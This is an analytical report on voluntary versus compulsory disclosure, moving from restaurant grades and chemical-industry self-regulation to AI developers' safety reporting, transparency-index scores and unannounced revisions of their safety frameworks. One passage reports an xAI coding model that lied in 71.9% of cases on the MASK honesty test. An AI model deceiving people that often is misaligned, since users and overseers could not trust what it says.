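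Each city in the county decided whether to make restaurants display the card. Restaurants in cities without this requirement had the same inspections and received the same cards, but could keep them out of sight. Cities made display compulsory at different times, most of them by the end of 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences in timing to compare compulsory and voluntary display across 13,544 restaurants.

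| Change after the cards began | Voluntary display | Compulsory display |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene scores | +3.9% | +5.3% |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +3.3% | +5.7% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −13% | −20% |

Voluntary display improved restaurants' hygiene scores about three-quarters as much as compulsory display did. But Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have started cleaning up because they expected display to become compulsory. Voluntary disclosure might therefore work less well when no mandate is expected.

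Before the grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose much more at A-grade restaurants than at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A did not do clearly better than those with a B, a C or no card on display. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think display was compulsory everywhere, so they assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. A B-grade restaurant could benefit from this mistake by hiding its card.

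In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) show that the finding on illness was probably a mistake. They report that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the finding, and that officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and infections were already falling across the region. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found an equally large apparent effect. The original model also assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed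 the same trend outside Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues corrected this, used the rest of Southern California for comparison, and found no effect of grading on illness.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they accept that the decline is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. That comparison is fairer because those counties had the same outbreak. Grading may still have prevented some illness, but these data do not show that it did.

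Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on hygiene scores and revenue. After the cards began, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, so some of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. But Jin and Leslie found that deductions for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, fell by about 19%. Inspectors would find such faults harder to overlook, so restaurants probably made some real improvements.

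Restaurant owners could have put their inspection scores in the window before 1998, but Jin and Leslie think the owners may have lacked a standard format that customers would recognise. If so, a government can get more voluntary disclosure just by designing a common form and having inspectors fill it in.

### Which firms stay silent

Salad dressing labels show more clearly which producers withhold information. Makers could choose whether to print a nutrition label until the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory for most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not.

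A shopper who knew this could have guessed that an unlabelled dressing was fatty. But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and the fattest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels would not have put them off. So unravelling had worked only partly, even though labels were cheap and credible.

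The law had the most effect on products whose makers had the most to hide. If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary disclosure could be common even while developers say nothing about the most dangerous models. This evidence covers only salad dressing, though, and shoppers' growing interest in low-fat food might explain some of the lost sales.

Progressive Grocer's *Study* reports that changing about 250,000 food labels under the labelling law cost the industry $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, or roughly $6,000 to $9,000 per label. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* (Moorman, Du and Mela, 2005) found that large firms had an advantage in responding, so a mandate can unintentionally protect them from smaller rivals.

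Businesses with good results sometimes choose not to disclose them. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011, with inspectors asking managers on arrival whether they wanted one. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the best disclosed less than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants were showing that they did not need a grade to attract customers. A respected AI developer might skip a report for the same reason, which would make a weaker rival's silence look less suspicious.

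### When company reporting became compulsory

In 1964 Congress required large companies whose shares traded over the counter to publish the kind of financial reports that the law had required of exchange-listed companies since 1934. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with similar listed ones that the new law did not affect. From when the law was first proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than would be expected from the comparison with listed companies.

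If investors valued the reports that highly, it is odd that more companies had not already published them. One explanation is that managers decide what to disclose, and some were benefiting from secrecy at shareholders' expense. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came from insiders' losses. The period they studied was also long enough for other events to have affected share prices.

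In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, which some already did voluntarily. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found that the affected companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to other European firms, with no significant change in their gross margins. The comparison assumes that the two groups otherwise faced similar pressures, which is uncertain because Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013.

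The emissions of many industrial plants were already available in a European register, but few investors would have added up the figures for each company. Part of the law's effect may therefore have come from putting a total in the annual report. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, also found that where information appears matters. When the review site Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9%.

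### A voluntary programme without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to AI developers' voluntary commitments. The American public lost trust in chemical companies in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

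In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business.

Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and they did not improve faster. They improved more slowly in the simpler models, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up members' progress. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement even if the programme caused none of it.

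King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care shows why compulsory data can be useful even when safety standards are voluntary. It does not directly compare voluntary with compulsory disclosure, because Responsible Care was a code of conduct. The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report. King and Lenox note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Without the register, outsiders would have had to rely largely on the companies' self-assessments.

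Later research found both better and worse results. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. This is some of the strongest evidence for a voluntary scheme.

Companies chose whether to join, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed something that affected membership but did not directly affect accidents. They used pressure from pollution regulators. If that pressure also made plants safer, their estimate overstates the programme's effect. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the accident rate without the programme was the same. Even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

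*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), by the same two researchers, found that Responsible Care made pollution worse. Members' plants emitted an estimated 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by other companies. This finding and the one on accidents could both be right, because an explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may have taken the programme seriously where it helped them avoid their own losses. An AI developer similarly has good commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing failures in its products, but less reason to spend money on preventing harm to strangers.

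The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry created its self-regulatory body. Investors may have believed the industry had become safer, or they may have expected less new regulation. King and Lenox warned that membership could act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. The same could happen with an AI safety commitment if customers gave every signatory equal credit.

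In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory for members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that the change had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Outside certification may fail if auditors check that a company has the right procedures but not whether those procedures work.

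American nuclear power companies seem to have regulated themselves more successfully. King and Lenox describe research by Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute inspected plants, and twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had few companies and limited price competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason the arrangement worked.

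### Conditions that recur

Voluntary schemes seem to work best when outsiders can understand the measure, someone independent checks it, the audience can act on it, and the government may impose a law if firms withhold information. The table shows how far each case met these four conditions.

| Condition | Los Angeles restaurants | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear power | AI safety reporting |
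|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple measure | Yes, a letter grade | No, companies set their own targets | No, but experts could judge plants | No |
| Independent checker | Yes, county inspectors | No | Yes, with a regulator behind it | Partly, usually at the developer's invitation |
| Audience able to act | Yes, diners | Weakly | Yes, the regulator | Partly, mainly large customers and regulators |
| Credible threat of law | Yes, cities were adopting the rule | Yes, but not aimed at individual laggards | Yes, the regulator could close a plant | Yes, and some places already have laws |

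AI safety reporting clearly meets only the last condition. Responsible Care shows that a general threat of regulation may not be enough, because an industry can respond by improving its image. In Los Angeles and in nuclear power, the threat applied to individual restaurants and plants. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that can act against a single developer for withholding a single report.

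A simple measure would be useful but hard to design. A single grade might encourage developers to do just enough to pass, or make evaluators reluctant to fail a model narrowly, as inspectors were reluctant to give scores just below 90. The Transparency Policy Project also describes findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A short list of standard tests, run the same way on every model, would be harder to manipulate than one overall grade.

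Reputation can partly make up for the missing conditions, since a developer that wants repeat business has a reason to be careful. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants this incentive, but franchised branches tended to take advantage of the chain's good name. Posted grades still improved hygiene significantly. Reputation may be a similarly incomplete incentive for AI developers, because much of the damage from one company's accident could fall on the whole industry.

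### Why rare and severe risks are different

Most of these studies concern harms that fall on the customer. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant reduces their own chance of getting ill. But a company that buys a cheap, dangerous AI model may benefit while other people bear nearly all the risk, so it might read the system card and buy the model anyway. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff conclude in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory food labels are usually better at giving buyers missing information than at dealing with harm to third parties. A disclosure law for AI may therefore need to inform regulators who can restrict a dangerous model, since customers have too little reason to avoid it.

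Rare harms are also hard to study. In the original data, Los Angeles had 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for food-borne illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that sounder methods could not reliably detect even substantial effects in numbers like these, because a few outbreaks caused most of the cases. AI catastrophes would be far rarer. If there were a 2% chance of one each year and disclosure halved it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that disclosure had helped.

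A developer's clean record is weak evidence that its safety reports are accurate. A restaurant with poor hygiene will probably fail an inspection or make someone ill before long, but a developer could neglect a severe risk for years without any visible consequence. The nuclear institute sent people to inspect how each plant operated, so that it could find dangerous plants without waiting for a meltdown. AI developers' reports on severe risks would need similar checks by people with access to the models and the test records.

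## How much AI developers have disclosed, as measured

Outsiders rarely have that kind of access, but they can count what developers publish, and two research projects have done so in detail. One scored companies against the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The other regularly scores them against a longer list of facts that its researchers think the public should have. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, so the projects are not fully independent.

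### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on only 76% of them, partly because the commitments are vague.

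The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to publish anything.

The seven companies that signed the commitments first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, that group scored higher partly because the commitments were easier for it to keep.

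For public reporting, the commitment that matters most here, the average score across seven indicators was 64%.

| Score for public reporting | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic |
| 86% | Amazon, Google, IBM, Nvidia |
| 71% | Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 43% to 57% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 14% | Apple |

OpenAI did worse here than overall because it had not adequately described its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

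The average makes safety reporting look better than it was. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Companies mostly published information that was easy to disclose or flattering, as the theory of costly disclosure would predict.

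### What a score of zero means

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they gave Palantir zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

Those companies may still have had good security. Describing defences in detail could help a thief, and the companies never promised to publish this information. Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that requires them to publish evidence of what they did.

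Later evidence suggests that some of the zeros were due to companies not disclosing what they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of the 13 companies it scored now disclosed how they protect their model weights. Some had published the information because the researchers asked for it.

A zero for public reporting is more serious, because the companies promised to publish, but it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, whereas the commitments apply only to models above a certain level of capability, and some signatories may never have released one. The researchers could also have missed hard-to-find documents on company websites.

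The study also cannot show whether signing made any difference, because it did not score companies that had not signed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score companies that make foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Only some of the indicators relate to safety, so a company could keep every safety promise and still get a low score.

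The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. It rose in 2024 after the researchers asked companies to submit reports in a standard format, instead of searching for public information themselves as they had in 2023. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A common format seems to have produced more disclosure without a legal duty, as the restaurant grade cards did in Los Angeles.

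The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for saying that its language model could generate text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Without these four companies, the 2025 average would have been 49. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by five or six points, about a third of the overall 17-point drop.

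The table shows scores for some of the main developers and for IBM, which came first in 2025. The last two columns show how many of the five indicators on risks and the five on reducing those risks each company met. Fortune (2023) reported most of the 2023 scores.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risks, 2025 | Safety measures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 | 4 |
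| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Stricter indicators cannot explain all the changes in scores, because IBM gained 31 points under the same rules while Meta lost 29. Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret because the company did not submit a report in 2025. The researchers had to write one from public information, and the reports they wrote scored about half as high as the ones that companies submitted. Anthropic did not submit a report either, but it lost only five points.

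According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This comparison does not depend on the indicators, but the researchers contacted a different set of companies each year. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere, which had all signed the White House commitments, were among those that declined in 2025. They had not promised to help with this index. One company that declined said its staff were too busy to write a report.

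### What companies stopped publishing

The strongest evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 Meta described which behaviours it permitted, restricted and prohibited in Llama 2. Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4, Meta's flagship model in 2025. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, and it disclosed the type of chips used to train the model but not how many.

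In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how it detects misuse and when it suspends or bans users. Its o3 system card contained much less on this. OpenAI also stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, though few people would have learned much from the name. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, stopped disclosing how much data, computing power and energy it used for training.

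Most of these losses have little to do with severe risks. OpenAI lost 14 points overall, but in 2025 it still met as many indicators on risks and safety measures as Anthropic did. Google had a higher total than OpenAI but met only one of the five risk indicators. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how much a company discloses about safety.

Companies still disclose much more about what their models can do than about their risks. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose its developer to lawsuits.

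### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

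The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions than ordinary consumers because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. This fits the idea that a sceptical audience produces more disclosure. But having business customers is not enough, since Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

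The largest developers may also have more to lose by publishing. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic described information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. IBM published almost everything, but it put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million. Competitors probably have less to gain from copying a small model than a frontier model.

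That argument works better for training methods than for safety results. A developer can report whether its model helped testers plan an attack without revealing how it trained the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the launch announcement did not mention safety.

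Google promised public reporting to the White House in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and in Seoul in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to fall under the White House commitments, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. On April 2, Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google did not say whether government institutes had also tested the model.

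Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on April 16, about three weeks after the launch. It was six pages long and lacked detailed results from tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until all its users had the model.

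Google explained that the model was still a preview. It said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after making the family generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google's rivals did not wait for a model to leave its experimental stage. Google was meanwhile making Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students, so the preview was not a small private trial.

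Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers of Gemini 2.5.

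Google faced several months of criticism for the delay but no formal penalty. The pressure may have led it to make one useful disclosure in August, about government testing, a question it had avoided in April. By then people had been using the model for five months.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* mentions the argument that the White House commitments do not require a company to publish the report when it releases the model. The commitments set no deadline for publication.

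### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card. It had made the same promise to the White House as Google, but argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though not enough to block its release. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether it was more dangerous than GPT-4o.

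OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because the version of the commitments it signed covers only models beyond the industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was probably more powerful than the models the commitments name, but by 2025 it was behind the newest ones. It therefore falls outside the promise if the frontier is understood to advance as new models are released.

OpenAI did publish a card that week for o3 and o4-mini, reporting that neither model reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That makes it less likely that GPT-4.1 reached the threshold. But models trained differently can behave differently, so the card does not replace testing GPT-4.1 itself.

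The criticism seems to have had some effect. In May, OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and said it would publish its internal safety test results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The company still maintained that GPT-4.1 did not need the same safety reporting as a frontier model.

OpenAI had also been late earlier in 2025, when it published the system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool.

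### xAI

xAI did not sign the White House commitments, but in Seoul it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. In the 2025 index it met none of the ten indicators on risks and safety measures for Grok 3, its flagship model that May. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says that xAI shared no information about the model's risks or what it did to reduce them.

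xAI did not submit a report to the index, whereas Google used its own to give reasons for withholding information. For Grok 3 there was therefore neither a late document to criticise nor an explanation to argue with. The visible consequence was a score of 14, which put xAI joint last with Midjourney, a company that makes image generators.

xAI's disclosure record is the weakest among the large American developers, but it covers only one model. The company may have published more for later releases.

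### Publishing practice in 2026

The 2025 edition of the index is still the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, cited that edition's finding that transparency had declined. The 2025 edition scored flagship models from May 2025, so it does not measure how well developers have documented the models they released in autumn 2026.

According to the same report, developers of frontier models rarely publish results on standard tests of responsible AI. As a result, readers often cannot compare one company's system card with another's.

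Google now keeps a public list of its model cards, including those for its music and video models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only one date for each card, which may be when Google first published it or last updated it. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, more than two months after that model's first card appeared. Readers therefore need an independent record of when a card first came out to tell whether it was late.

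*MÖVE* (June 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act. Scores averaged 64% of the available points and ranged from 43% to 90%. The highest went to Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed to comply with the Act. The top ten models all had downloadable weights, and several dated from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the newest closed models.

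Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of downloadable models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can run these models themselves and test them more freely than closed models, but they still have to trust what the developer says about how it made them.

Among the large developers, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best record of publishing risk results at launch in 2025, though OpenAI did so only for models it considered frontier. Google published later and in less detail. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI published the least. This ranking may have changed since, particularly because SB 53 now requires some of this reporting.

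### Flouting, decomposition or uneven compliance

None of these companies openly rejected the norm the way Trump eventually did with his tax returns. xAI came closest in practice, since it signed a promise and then published almost nothing about Grok 3's risks.

The actions of Google and OpenAI look more like decomposition. Google said it was keeping its promise but decided that a full report could wait until a preview was over. OpenAI decided that the norm did not apply to GPT-4.1. Each interpretation suited the company that made it and would be easy to repeat, because a developer can call any release a preview, and a developer that has a stronger model can say that a new one is not at the frontier.

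The commitments left these questions open. Decomposition implies that a norm once had a clearer meaning, but this one was less than two years old. Google and OpenAI may have been testing what it required, much as early presidential candidates did when they released a single return or a summary.

Compliance across the industry has been uneven. Some companies became more open while others disclosed less, and there is no sign that one company's silence leads all the others to stop. Journalists and lawmakers noticed the missing reports, and Google and OpenAI both published more afterwards. However, Google had promised its model card before most of the criticism, so the pressure may only have sped up its release.

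The norm seems to influence whether the leading developers publish something more than when they publish it or what they include. Competition affects timing most, because waiting for a report can delay a launch. In the spring of 2025, Google launched first and published later, so the norm did not bind it on timing.

Clearer wording would remove some of these excuses, even without a law. Developers could agree that a release begins when the public can first use a model, as the British lawmakers proposed, and that every major new model needs at least a short safety report. A company that published late could then no longer claim to have kept its promise.

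## How AI developers' safety commitments have been revised

Developers can also change what they have promised. Anthropic, for example, has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Someone checking whether a developer kept a promise will usually open the latest version of its safety framework, which may no longer contain that promise.

### Measuring silent revision

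In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers omit changes from their own accounts of a revision. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks from the 12 developers that have published one, including files that developers replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had issued at least two numbered or dated versions, and Zhu traced 12 of their revisions one commitment at a time.

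A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, even weakly, so "we may" counts as well as "we must". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded whether the commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, gone or moved to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that were not in the older one.

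A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firm the obligation is (as when "may" replaces "will"), how much the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Renumbering a section is not a material change.

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and put it into one of three groups:

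- **Announced.** In 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog gave both phrases.
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction.
- **Silent.** In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The 2025 version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog covers the change.

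The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 material changes in its 2025 revision, partly announced 14, and made the other 10 without announcing them. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 24% (10 of 42), or 57% (24 of 42) if partly announced changes are included.

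### What developers left out

The table gives Zhu's results. The last column covers only changes to existing commitments, and "weakened" there includes the few commitments that moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
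| OpenAI 2 (2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 2 (2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft (2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–26) | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

In the eight revisions that came with an account, developers left 64% of material changes out of that account on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. For about a third of the changes, they named only the general area, so readers had to find the change themselves. Readers who only want to know which sections changed do somewhat better, since the rates fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments.

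xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left it out of these averages. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. By June 2026 xAI had replaced the numerical limit with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable.

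Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or moved them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so the frameworks did not necessarily shrink. When these additions are included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. The 75% includes changes that loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another, which Zhu counted as weakenings. Without these mixed cases, the figure is 70%.

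Developers were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. On the strict reading, they made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so developers mentioned the general area of a change about equally often in both cases. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In 2025 it dropped the number and the dates, and told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

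Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a changelog may record only the changes they had in mind, but that would not explain why weakenings get less notice than strengthenings. An organisation's wish to look good would explain the difference. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since the writers may just be more enthusiastic about new measures.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them on the strict reading. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

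Developers occasionally change the text without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file of its framework under the same version number, so readers who had downloaded the original could not tell from the number that the text had changed. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the replacement covered only those that exceed them.

### How reliable the figures are

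Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 others. Zhu also had Claude models repeat the coding, and re-examined every entry for which a repeat run gave a different result. No second person coded the documents independently, and Zhu both wrote the coding rules and decided the disputed entries. Anthropic's model also helped to assess Anthropic, which is awkward, though Zhu published the coding with quotations from both versions so that others can check it.

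The coders agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Rechecking the disputed entries lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to cite.

Eight revisions are too few for firm comparisons between companies. OpenAI's revision, for instance, strengthened only two existing commitments. Zhu also had no similar figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

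The rate also gives every change equal weight, so holding an internal discussion half as often counts the same as dropping a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Two of the most important changes were OpenAI's clause about its rivals and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. Both companies announced their changes and gave reasons, so these cases are useful for judging whether competition weakens commitments.

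### Promises that depend on rivals

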